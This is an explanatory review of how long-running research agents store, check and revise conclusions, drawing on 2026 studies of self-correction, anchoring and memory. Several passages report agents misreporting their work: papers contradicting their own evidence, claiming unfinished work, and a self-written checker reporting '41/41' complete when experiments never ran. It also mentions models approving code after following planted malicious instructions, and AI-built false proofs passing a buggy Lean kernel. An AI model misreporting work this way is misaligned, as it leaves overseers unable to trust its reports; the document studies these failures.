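An agent can keep its source records in files outside the context window and use a summary to find them. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a system of this kind. The agent can rewrite its knowledge, procedures and plans, but consolidation doesn't change the recorded history, so the agent can re-evaluate its earlier conclusions. If storage or privacy limits prevent the agent from keeping everything, it should at least keep the records its current conclusions are based on.

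The agent should also choose when to summarise, for example at the end of an experiment, rather than summarising after every action. Under forced consolidation, GPT-5.4 finished at 59.0% when puzzles came in batches of 32 and at 43.2% when they came one at a time. If the context window fills up in the middle of an experiment and the agent has to compact, it should save the raw results first.

The agent should take the claims in each new summary from the records, and use the last summary only to spot duplicates and gaps. If there are too many records to read at once, it can summarise them one topic at a time, which also makes it less likely to merge unrelated findings. Summarising from the records takes more work than editing the old summary, so it makes most sense for conclusions that other work depends on.

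Finally, each line of a summary needs links to the records it is based on. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of memory systems, found that a substantial portion keep no usable route back to the evidence. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a link can be useful even if it contains no information about the answer, because it makes the exact evidence easier to recover. For example, "See M1" does not include the gauge reading of 45, but the agent can use it to find the record that does.

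A summarising prompt can ask for such links, and one in *Use and Disuse* (2026) requires every conclusion to include its own evidence. But Liu and Zhao found that models cited insufficient evidence for 42.5% of notes in one collection and 51.0% in another. A wider search of the history found the missing support for about 60% of those notes. An agent should therefore search the records before discarding a poorly supported note.

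For the steel study, a summary line could read "In this study's samples, the coating cut metal loss by 25%, assuming the gauge reads 5 micrometres too high, which nobody has checked (M1, M2, note A; all version 1)." This is much longer than "coating cuts corrosion 25%", but it makes the result easy to correct. After the recalibration, the agent finds 45 and 35 in M1 and M2, adds 5 to each, and gets a 20% reduction.

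An agent with linked notes still has to follow the links. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tests agents with one-line notes, each linked to an unchangeable source record. Looking up a note returns the original record and any later record that replaces it. The note doesn't show whether a correction exists, so an agent that doesn't look up the note will go on using the old version.

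## Whether models can find errors in their own earlier work

An agent that follows every link from C1 back to the readings and note A still has to detect that the 25% is wrong, locate the fault in note A, and correct the figure. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It may flag the result as suspicious but blame the arithmetic. Or it may be able to work out the 20% once someone mentions the gauge, but never bring up the gauge without being prompted.

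### From self-refinement to reasoning models

In 2023 many researchers hoped that models could improve their work just by going over it again. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) describes two early methods. In Self-Refine, a model revises its own output over several rounds of feedback. In Reflexion, an agent writes down its reflections after a failed attempt and uses them in the next one.

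*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied intrinsic self-correction, in which a model tries to correct its answer without outside feedback. The models struggled to do this on reasoning problems, and sometimes did worse after reviewing their answers.

Some arithmetic shows how a review can do harm. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of its answers right, and a review fixes a share *f* of the wrong answers but spoils a share *s* of the right ones. The review raises accuracy only if

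(1 − *a*)*f* > *as*.

A more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones that a review could change to wrong. If 90% of its initial answers are right, a review that corrects 30% of the wrong answers will still lower accuracy if it changes more than 3.3% of the right ones to wrong.

According to *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, models' main difficulty is finding mistakes, and fixing them is easier. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) also found that four small open models had trouble finding errors, but they weren't good at fixing them either. Even when the researchers showed them where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems. Inserting an expression of uncertainty into their reasoning did steer them away from wrong paths, but they were bad at raising such doubts themselves.

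Developers have since trained models to correct themselves. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) mentions two such methods, SCoRe and S²R, which use reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for good results. The training of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, also includes many corrections. But models may have some ability to correct themselves even before such training. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into models' step-by-step reasoning. A range of open models, including some not trained for long reasoning, corrected such errors within the same answer.

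### The same error in the model's words or the user's

A model may leave an error standing because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it has that knowledge but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued, and keeping the wording otherwise identical. The tests used trivial questions with wrong answers, school maths problems with a planted error, and harder maths problems with errors that a language model had actually made.

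Tsui calls the gap between the two versions the self-correction blind spot, and defines it as

1 − (success rate on errors in the model's own reply) / (success rate on errors in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 40% of its own has a blind spot of 50%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger closed model.

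When Tsui added the single word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, almost level with DeepSeek-R1, the same developer's reasoning model. But every answer in this test contained an error, so the figures don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and Tsui traces the difference to training data. In ordinary training sets, the typical example contains no words like "Wait" or "However" that mark a correction. In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains between 30 and 170 such words. Training a small Llama model further on only 5,306 examples from one of these sets cut its blind spot by 76%. Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning first, still had the blind spot when reasoning was off.

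Tsui planted the errors behind the 64.5% figure, and many were ones the model would not have made, so the figure is not a rate of missed errors in real use. When Tsui moved errors that models had made into the user's message, the models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors a model could have caught. The result also suggests that research agents may miss most of their own errors even when those errors are presented as someone else's.

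### Whether stronger models make deeper errors

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured the three abilities separately. Three models each solved 500 of the more complex problems from a school maths benchmark, and Li then asked them to review the solutions they had got wrong:

| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
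| Wrong solutions | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Judged wrong by the model itself | 56.7% | 81.5% | 10.1% |
| Fixed on review | 16.7% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| Fixed with the model's own hint about where the error was | 26.7% | 15.5% | 12.8% |
| Fixed over up to three rounds | 20.0% | 67.9% | 60.8% |

The most accurate model fixed the smallest share of its errors on review. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. A model notices a slip in arithmetic when it goes through the steps again, but it tends to miss a misreading of the problem. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's.

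The idea is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and fixed five. If it had fixed eight, it would have matched GPT-3.5's rate. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two models' rates. Claude and GPT-3.5 don't fit the pattern, since Claude was slightly more accurate and also fixed slightly more of its errors. All three models are old, and nobody checked their classification of the errors.

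Hints about the location of an error hurt GPT-3.5 and Claude, but DeepSeek went from five fixes to eight with them, contrary to Li's conclusion that they hurt all the models. The models generated the hints themselves, so many may have pointed to the wrong step.

The results for Claude are the most useful for a research agent. It recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong but fixed 29%, so it must have fixed many errors without first noticing them. Li attributes this to Claude solving the problem again and getting it right. An agent can likewise re-derive an old conclusion without first asking whether it looks wrong. If the two answers differ, at least one of them is mistaken.

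Li's models reviewed only wrong answers, but an agent has no answer key, so it has to review its right answers too. DeepSeek's five fixes would not have improved its overall accuracy if the same review had also changed five of its 470 right answers, about 1%, to wrong ones.

### Judging work as one's own

Agents often have to rate their own work as well as correct it, for example when they decide whether a program is ready to use. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write fixes for software bugs and rate how likely the fixes were to be correct. The software's own tests showed which fixes worked. When a model rated a fix in a new conversation, where the fix appeared in the user's message, a working fix got a higher rating than a failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated the fix in the same reply, and to 92%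 when the rating came as a follow-up question.

The drop came mainly from higher ratings for bad fixes, the ones a check is supposed to stop. In another test, the models had followed malicious instructions that researchers had planted in the code. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve the resulting code when it was presented as their own. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently help.

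Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect. The bias appeared when the work was in the model's own turns in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually written the work. So the bias might be weaker for an agent that reads C1 from a file weeks later than for one that has just worked it out. This is a guess, because Khullar and colleagues did not test agents over long tasks.

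Labels alone can matter in other kinds of work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models, most of them from 2026, chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 and rated their own and each other's choices. The models wrote no text, so they couldn't recognise their own style. Without labels, they did not favour their own choices once the researchers accounted for quality and excluded two models that gave nearly everything similar scores.

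The researchers then labelled each set of ingredients as the judge's own or as another model's, and half of the labels were false. Sets labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale, whoever had really chosen them. Compared with the unlabelled scores, the bias often ran both ways:

- Six models raised the scores of sets labelled as their own and lowered those of sets labelled as another model's.
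- Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only raised their "own".
- GPT-5.5 only marked down the "other".
- Llama 4 Maverick marked down both, but the "other" more.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, which are closer to what a research agent has to judge. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10, and it also raised scores for novelty and excitement. It lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1, so the bias toward work labeled as the model's own was not uniform across criteria.

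These results conflict less with those of Khullar and colleagues than they seem to. In the code experiments, changing the stated author typically moved a model's average rating by less than half a point out of 10, so a shift of 0.2 would be consistent with those results. Judging code also depends less on taste than judging stories does. An agent should still record the author of each conclusion, but it can omit the author when it passes the conclusion to a reviewer.

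### Lenient checks on open research problems

Most research questions, unlike school maths problems and bug fixes, have no known answer. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. The agents ran on 2026 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed each problem as a follow-up to one of their own papers and listed what a good follow-up would need. The agents had no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it assess its own work, for up to five rounds or until it judged the paper complete.

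None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the honesty check. In 85 papers, the reported numbers contradicted the agent's own evidence, and 68 claimed work the agent had not completed. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing the honesty check, but it was also the judge, so its lead warrants some caution.

The researchers then read 64 of the runs themselves. In 58 of them they found lenient self-verification, meaning that the agent took a limited check as proof of something broader or accepted a result despite evidence against it. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings each, but the program that launched the experiments included these families at only one setting. The agent then wrote a second program to check that everything had run. It took the list of experiments for this check from the launch program, when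 it should have used the original plan. The checker reported "41/41" complete, although four planned experiments had never run, and the agent continued to trust that figure in later reviews.

Agents often detected a problem without fixing it. In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or carried on with a worse solution. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed a target and had done worse on all three materials it was meant to transfer to. It then wrote the paper and checked that the records were complete. Agents can also fail to act on new evidence that someone else gives them.

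### Checks that bring in something new

A model that rereads its own work tends to miss the same errors again, because the text and the model are the same. A check is more useful if it could reveal an error even when the original reasoning looked fine.

Tests can find errors in an agent's earlier code, because a program either produces the expected output or it doesn't. The agent should take the expected output from the task or from known results. Taking it from the agent's own program repeats the mistake behind "41/41". A reference implementation, an existing program that people trust, can supply the right answers for many inputs. The comparison has to cover enough cases, which Claude's early tests in the cosmology project did not.

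Recomputation means working a figure out again from the source records, preferably with new code. It catches arithmetic mistakes, bugs and copying errors. It can take little compute, and an agent could do it for every number in a report. It should catch many of the contradictions that Lee and colleagues found between papers and evidence.

A separate instance of the model can review work that has no test. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a fresh session review the finished work without seeing the conversation that produced it, so that earlier reasoning can't anchor the reviewer. In the original analysis, this beat both a single review in the same session and a repeated one. The advantage over a single review now looks doubtful. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalyses the data, which cover 30 pieces of work with 150 known errors, after leaving out one run of uncertain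 origin. Fresh sessions scored 28.6% and single same-session reviews 27.1% on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, a difference that is not statistically significant.

Both scores are low, which suggests that reviewers miss most errors for reasons other than bias toward their own work. In a related experiment, a second round of review raised the number of false alarms by 62% and made the overall result worse.

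A reviewer probably finds more errors when given a specific question. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) cites a 1995 controlled experiment in which inspectors who worked from particular scenarios found more faults in software requirements than those who used a checklist or no method. A reviewer of C1 could start from the scenario "note A is wrong".

The fresh sessions in these experiments saw the finished work, including its answer. An agent can instead give a separate instance the evidence but not the conclusion. For C1, that means the readings, note A and the question of how much the coating cuts metal loss, but not the 25%. The second instance then has to derive its own figure. If it uses the same model, it may make the same mistakes as the first, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks.

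### When the checker has a bug

Formal proofs probably get the strictest checks in research. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Even so, the kernel had a bug that let it accept a false proof.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof.

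*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on the forum Tildes, quotes the developers' explanation at length. The kernel did not check one part of certain data type definitions. A faulty expression there could make the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows, including that the Collatz conjecture is false. Ordinary Lean files would not have triggered the bug, because another part of Lean catches the faulty expression before it reaches the kernel. Kumar's file bypassed that part. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reported a much shorter proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later.

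Lean users can guard against such bugs by running a proof through a second, independent kernel. In a June 2026 presentation, Lean (2026) argued that disagreement between kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. But the supposed disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote separately in another programming language. That version had an unrelated bug, which the latest version had already fixed, and the proof exploited both this bug and the one in the official kernel. A third kernel, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because its developers had carried over that part of the code. In the release notes for the fix, Lean (2026) urged users who have to guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

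More bugs emerged within weeks. According to release notes of 21 August (Lean, 2026), nanoda also accepted a false proof based on one of them. It rejected two other false proofs, which an OpenAI agent had built on a different bug.

Formal checking is still a reasonable choice, since it took two separate bugs to get the false disproof past both programs. But the case shows that a conclusion depends partly on the check that supports it. Suppose an agent had saved "The Collatz conjecture is false" with a link to Kumar's file and the remark "verified". After the fix, a later session would find nothing in the record to show that the proof needed rechecking. If the record also named the versions of Lean and nanoda that accepted the proof, the agent could search for every conclusion that relied on those versions and run the proofs again.

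### Checks for the gauge

In the steel study, the agent could have checked C1 in several ways before it sent report R. Most of them would have confirmed the wrong figure:

| Check | What it shows | Catches the gauge error? |
|---|---|---|
| Redo the arithmetic | 25% again | No |
| Write a new program that starts from the readings and note A | 25% again | No |
| Measure the same samples again with the same gauge | 45 and 35 micrometres again | No |
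| Give a separate instance the readings and note A, but not C1 | 25% again, perhaps with a warning that nobody has checked note A | Only if the agent acts on the warning |
| Measure a reference sample with a known loss of 60 micrometres | A reading of 55, where note A predicts 65 | Yes |
| Work out the loss from the samples' weights before and after exposure | Losses of 50 and 40 micrometres | Yes |

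The first four checks rely on the gauge or note A without testing it, so ten separate instances could agree on 25% without adding any evidence for it. A second gauge would help only if nobody had calibrated it against the first, since calibration could carry over the first gauge's error. Similarly, lean4lean could not protect against a bug it had inherited.

Weighing uses a different instrument, but it requires weights from before the exposure, so the agent has to plan for it. The reference sample is more practical because the agent can measure it at any time. If the sample's true loss is 60 micrometres and the gauge reads 55, the agent learns that note A is wrong and can use the 5-micrometre error to correct C1 to 20%.

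If the agent uses the reference sample, it should add the sample, its certificate and the date of the measurement to C1's evidence. The 20% would then depend on the 60 micrometres, so the agent would have to correct C1 again if someone later found that the certificate was wrong.

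## Weighing new evidence against an old conclusion

Suppose the agent in the steel study measures the reference sample and gets 55 micrometres, where note A predicts 65. Nothing in that result refers to coatings or to the 25% in C1, so the agent may treat it as a gauge maintenance issue and never connect it to C1. Or it may make the connection but stay closer to 25% than the evidence warrants, an error called anchoring. If it moves only halfway to the correct 20%, it arrives at 22.5%, and the coating still passes the client's 22% threshold.

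### Missing the connection

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether models notice that something they learned earlier no longer holds. Each of its 400 scenarios hides two statements by a user in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens. The later statement undermines the earlier one without openly contradicting it. In one scenario, the user mentions cycling to work every day and months later reports a broken leg.

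Some of the conflicts concern a single fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. Others are propagated, meaning that a change in one fact undermines another. For example, the broken leg undermines the earlier fact about cycling, and a faulty gauge undermines C1.

Chao and colleagues asked three kinds of question about each scenario:

- A direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
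- A request with a false premise, such as a maintenance plan for the bike "since the user rides a bike every day".
- An ordinary request that mentions neither statement, such as a commute plan for this week.

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for conflicts about a single fact and the second is for propagated conflicts.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
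|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the plain models, with 55.2%. All of them had both statements in their context window, so the problem was using the new information, not finding it. False premises caused the most trouble. A research agent faces one when a client asks, "Since the coating cuts metal loss by 25%, how much longer will the pipe last?" The agent might use the 25% in its answer even if it would say that C1 is out of date when asked directly.

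Most existing memory software didn't help. LightMem, the best of the five systems tested, retrieved the new statement for 77.5% of the false-premise questions, but 99% of the answers still failed. When the new statement first arrived, LightMem had often found the old one too, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

Chao and colleagues' CUPMem makes the decision when new information arrives instead of waiting for a question. It looks up the old entries that the information could affect, directly or indirectly, and a model decides whether each one still holds, is stale, has a replacement or is now unknown. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but each update requires extra model calls. CUPMem helped less with ordinary requests, where Gemini did better without it. It uses a fixed scheme of everyday topics to find indirect effects. A research agent could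 instead follow its dependency links and review everything that rests on note A.

Some of the failures in STALE are debatable. In one example, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, and the model is supposed to infer that the user has moved away. But the user could be on holiday, so a careful model might keep the old address and ask whether the user has moved.

### Evidence that agents collect and ignore

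Research agents also overlook evidence that they gathered themselves. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (April 2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues reported on more than 25,000 agent runs in eight fields, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown ions in a solution. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the steps in a sample of traces, the logs of what an agent wrote and did. In 68% of the traces, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In only 26% did the agent revise a belief because evidence refuted it.

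The 26% is a share of all traces, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent, so it is not the chance that an agent changes its mind when it is wrong. The 68% probably includes some ignored results that didn't matter, since agents ignored evidence most often (82% of traces) in tasks that mainly required carrying out a procedure, and these included the tasks they did best. But the rate was still 60% in tasks that required agents to test hypotheses, where results matter most.

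The three models in the study (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) date from 2024 and 2025, so current agents may do better. One of the three also produced the labels, which agreed with human labels 95.7% of the time on the 25 traces that people labelled too. An agent can take a result into account without writing that down, and the labels would miss it.

### Whether better software can help

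Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that developers can't fix these failures by improving the scaffold, the software that runs the model in a loop and connects it to tools. In their statistical analysis of task success, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the scaffold for 1.5%.

But they compared only two scaffolds, both plain loops that differed mainly in how the model writes its tool calls. Neither required the agent to state a belief or revisit one, so the comparison can't show how much a different kind of scaffold would change the results.

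Takahara and Mizoguchi used a different kind of scaffold, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, to get GPT-5.5 to update its beliefs after most pieces of evidence. Their result contradicts the claim that scaffolds barely affect behaviour, but it doesn't show that the answers improved. CUPMem is better evidence of improvement, because it made the same model much more accurate.

Another experiment by Ríos-García and colleagues supports their view more strongly. They gave agents the first steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to raise the success rate in procedural tasks, but in the hypothesis-testing fields and in planning chemical syntheses, agents improved only when they received almost the entire run. Software can make an agent consider the evidence, but how well the agent weighs it still depends on the model.

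### How a first answer affects the next

Models that consider new evidence tend to adjust their beliefs in the right direction. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that every model it tested raised its belief in a hypothesis, on average, after supporting results and lowered it after refuting ones. The size of the changes differed greatly between models, though they all saw the same results in the same order, so at least some must have changed their beliefs by the wrong amount.

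One influence on the next answer is the model's own previous answer, which is still in its context window. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied this in 22 open models. Each model got a yes/no question such as "Is chess a sport?" Armstrong filled in "yes" or "no" as if the model had answered, then asked a different question about chess. The effect of the first answer is

(log-odds of a second "yes" after a first "yes") − (log-odds of a second "yes" after a first "no").

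The two conversations differ in a single word, so that word must cause any difference in the probability of a second "yes". Changing the word shifted that probability by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model.

Armstrong traced most of the effect to one pattern in each model's internal activity, the difference between its states after "yes" and after "no". Removing that pattern eliminated at least 83% of the effect in every model. But the pattern affects later answers differently across models. In 15 of the 22 models, a first "yes" made a second "yes" less likely for most pairs of questions. Some of this is reasonable, since a model that calls chess a sport may be less likely to call it mainly a hobby. Yet when Armstrong changed only the standing instructions for one Qwen3 model, from answering a survey to being a helpful assistant,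 the share of pairs in which a first "yes" made a second more likely rose from 12% to 81%.

The tests used short opinion questions with inserted answers, and the models had at most 73 billion parameters, so the numbers don't apply to a research agent with a saved figure of 25%. But the direction of the influence varied, which suggests that an agent can't cancel the effect of an old answer by applying a standard correction. It is safer to leave the old answer out of the context window at first.

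### When models stick to a first answer

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests models on reasoning in which new facts can overturn a justified conclusion. This includes reasoning with defaults, which are rules that hold unless there is an exception. For example, birds fly by default, but penguins don't. The test uses invented words so that models can't rely on prior knowledge. The model is given one fact at a time and must judge after each whether the conclusion follows.

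GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of the default problems in which the correct answer changed, and Qwen3-32B did so in 48%. On simpler problems, where subcategories inherit the properties of their categories, the rates were 5% and 22%. Sadhu and colleagues attribute such differences to the variety of updates in the default problems. These updates include distractions, chains of exceptions and sources of unequal authority, all of which also occur in a long investigation.

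Some models correctly labelled a fact as weakening the conclusion but didn't change their answer. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of weakening updates correctly but gave the right answer about the conclusion after only 20.3% of them. An agent could likewise write in its log that the recalibration undermines C1 but leave C1 in place.

The order of the questions also mattered. Sadhu and colleagues normally asked the models first whether the conclusion held and then whether the new fact had strengthened or weakened it. When they reversed the order, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at labelling weakening updates fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and most of the models they retested also got worse at judging the conclusion. This suggests asking an agent "How much does the coating cut metal loss, given everything on file?" before asking "Does the recalibration weaken C1?"

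Reasoning before answering cut the share of default problems in which Qwen3-32B stuck to its first answer from 48% to 3%. But in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) found that an irrelevant number in business scenarios pulled the estimates of all seven models towards it, and longer reasoning didn't reduce the pull. The results probably differ because a model can reach DERELAB's answers by working through rules, whereas the business scenarios call for judgement. Reasoning should therefore help with C1, which is a calculation, but it may help less with a question like whether the coating would also protect other steels.

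### Why order matters more during a search

An agent that searches for evidence sees it piece by piece and decides when to stop. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, compared this with receiving all the evidence at once. They tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on small collections of documents they wrote about fictional people and events. The first page of search results always had one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. The researchers swapped the order of the right-answer and wrong-answer documents.

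Agents adopted the wrong answer more often when the misleading document came first. The increase ranged from 7.6 to 66 percentage points in the nine models with a clear effect. When the models instead received all the evidence in full and didn't need to search, its order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

The difference has several causes. One is that agents in this experiment could make only three calls, counting both searches and documents opened, and the results page showed just nine words of each document, so an agent could easily stop after opening the first one. In the misleading-first trials, Claude Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 where it opened the document with the right answer, but it did in 43% of the 142 where it didn't open that document. Missing the right document isn't the whole explanation, because MiniMax M2.5 was wrong in 66% of trials even after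 opening it.

The full set of evidence was also more informative. In an example from Xiao and Yu's paper, three documents support the right answer and two support the wrong one. An agent that has seen only one document for each answer has no good reason to prefer either, so the order in which it saw them may decide which it chooses.

Earlier work can bias a search too. When the history contained ten steps down a dead end, eight of nine models were less likely to change strategy than after a neutral history of about the same length. For seven of the eight, the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 points. Telling the model that someone else had done the earlier work made no detectable difference, so relabelling old notes is unlikely to remove the bias.

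A wrong suggestion from the user did more damage. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points when the user proposed a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it, mostly because the agent retrieved less of the opposing evidence. The search tool matched keywords, so queries containing the suggested name tended to return documents that supported it. An agent that searches its files for "coating 25%" will similarly find its own old notes, so it should also search for "gauge calibration".

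### DeepRewind

One remedy is to make agents slower to accept conclusions. *DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) extends an existing web research agent with software that can block a conclusion before the agent accepts it, or undo one it has already accepted.

The software keeps a typed graph, a network in which every item and link has a stated type. The items are sources, evidence, claims, hypotheses, assumptions, commitments, plan steps and pieces of draft text. The links include "supports", "contradicts" and "depends on". The model that predicts changes to the graph can't alter sources or evidence, so source records stay separate from conclusions.

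When the agent is about to commit to a claim, GPT-4o predicts how the graph would change. The software then scores the risk with four numbers between 0 and 1:

- *k* is how much the commitment narrows the field of hypotheses. It is the fall in entropy, a measure of how evenly belief is spread, divided by the highest possible entropy.
- *l* is the share of the evidence about the claim, weighted by strength and reliability, that contradicts it.
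- *g* is the cost of undoing the commitment. With *n* later items to redo, it is 3*n*/20, up to a maximum of 1.
- *t* is the estimated chance that the research still to come would expose a contradiction.

The score is

(*k* + *l* + *g*)/3 × (1 − *t*),

and the software blocks the commitment if this exceeds 0.35. It also blocks any claim with substantial evidence on both sides and a belief near 50%. The agent can then gather more evidence or reword the claim. In one example, the agent wants to recommend renewables with storage over a mix that includes nuclear power, with belief at 62% to 38%. The software advises it to look first for evidence on extreme weather.

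The formula is lenient toward claims that nothing contradicts yet. Their *l* is 0, so the first factor is at most 2/3. If *t* is 0.5, the software's default when it has no estimate, the score can't exceed 0.33 and the software always lets the agent commit. C1 was such a claim when the agent saved it. The software could have blocked it only if its estimate of *t* had been lower, for instance because nobody planned to check the gauge.

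After a commitment, the software watches for new evidence. It triggers a rollback if a contradicting item has a source reliability of at least 0.75 and a strength of at least 0.6, and belief in the claim falls below 0.5. Belief is

1/(1 + e^−(*b* + *S* − *C*)),

where *b* is a constant, and *S* and *C* are the total supporting and contradicting evidence, with each item counted as strength times reliability. A rollback withdraws the commitment, marks the text and plans that depend on it as stale, and keeps findings with independent support. It needs no further model calls.

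The totals can mislead when several items share a fault. Suppose *b* is 0, the two readings and note A each count 0.8 in favour of C1, and the recalibration counts 0.95 against it. Belief in C1 is still 0.81, which is too high to trigger a rollback. But if the agent has also recorded "the gauge reads 5 micrometres too high" as a separate commitment, supported only by note A, belief in that commitment falls to 0.46, which does trigger one. The agent should therefore count new evidence against the specific assumption it tests as well as against the final result.

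With GPT-4o as the agent, evidence later invalidated 31.7% of commitments in ordinary runs, compared with 13.1% under DeepRewind. Blocking alone reduced the figure to 14.5%, and rollback alone reduced it only to 31.2%. But this measure counts a commitment as invalidated even if the software later undid it, so it is a poor measure of rollback's value. A fairer measure is the share of expected findings that appeared in the final report. On one benchmark, DRBench, this share rose from 16.2% to 17.8% with rollback alone, 19.0% with blocking alone and 19.6% with both.

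DeepRewind made about five extra model calls per task and took 14% more time. Abaskohi and colleagues did not check whether its predictions were accurate, and they tried only a few settings and reported the best. They also found that DeepRewind leaves stale work in place when the graph lacks the relevant link. Their agents worked for at most ten rounds, so nobody knows how well the graph would work over weeks.

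### Keeping rival explanations open

An agent is less likely to defend C1 if it has written down what else could be true. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) describes a scaffold that keeps rival accounts along with the outcomes they predict, and screens each proposed test by which accounts it could refute. For the gauge, the predictions in micrometres might look like this:

| Explanation | Reading for the reference sample (true loss 60) | Reading if bare steel is measured again | Cut in metal loss |
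|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge reads 5 too high | 65 | 45 | 25% |
| Gauge is accurate | 60 | 45 | 22.2% |
| Gauge reads 5 too low | 55 | 45 | 20% |

Only the reference sample distinguishes between the three explanations.

This requires the agent to keep longer notes and derive each prediction, but it may reduce the number of experiments needed. *EvoSCM* (2026) describes an agent that maintains a population of competing causal hypotheses. It outperformed the baseline agents in all three domains tested and made better use of its experimental budget. The agent also expresses each hypothesis as an explicit causal model, so maintaining competing hypotheses may not be the only reason it did better.

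A simpler option is to add an instruction to the prompt. Xiao and Yu told agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis after a user had suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy rose by 30.1 points for GLM-5 and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next, but fell by 10.5 for MiniMax M2.5, even though MiniMax opened opposing evidence more often. A different instruction, to read at least one source for each candidate answer, barely changed Qwen3-Next's accuracy. Developers should test such instructions on their own model before relying on them.

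### Reading the evidence before the old verdict

An agent can also reduce anchoring by changing what it reads first. When the recalibration arrives, it should:

1. Collect the readings, note A and the recalibration without opening C1's claim or derivation.
2. Put them all in the context window together.
3. Work out the cut in metal loss and save the answer.
4. Open C1 and explain any difference.

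This routine follows from Armstrong's finding that earlier answers affect later ones, and from Xiao and Yu's finding that the order of evidence matters less when all of it is visible. No experiment here tests this exact routine. A fresh session makes the first step easier.

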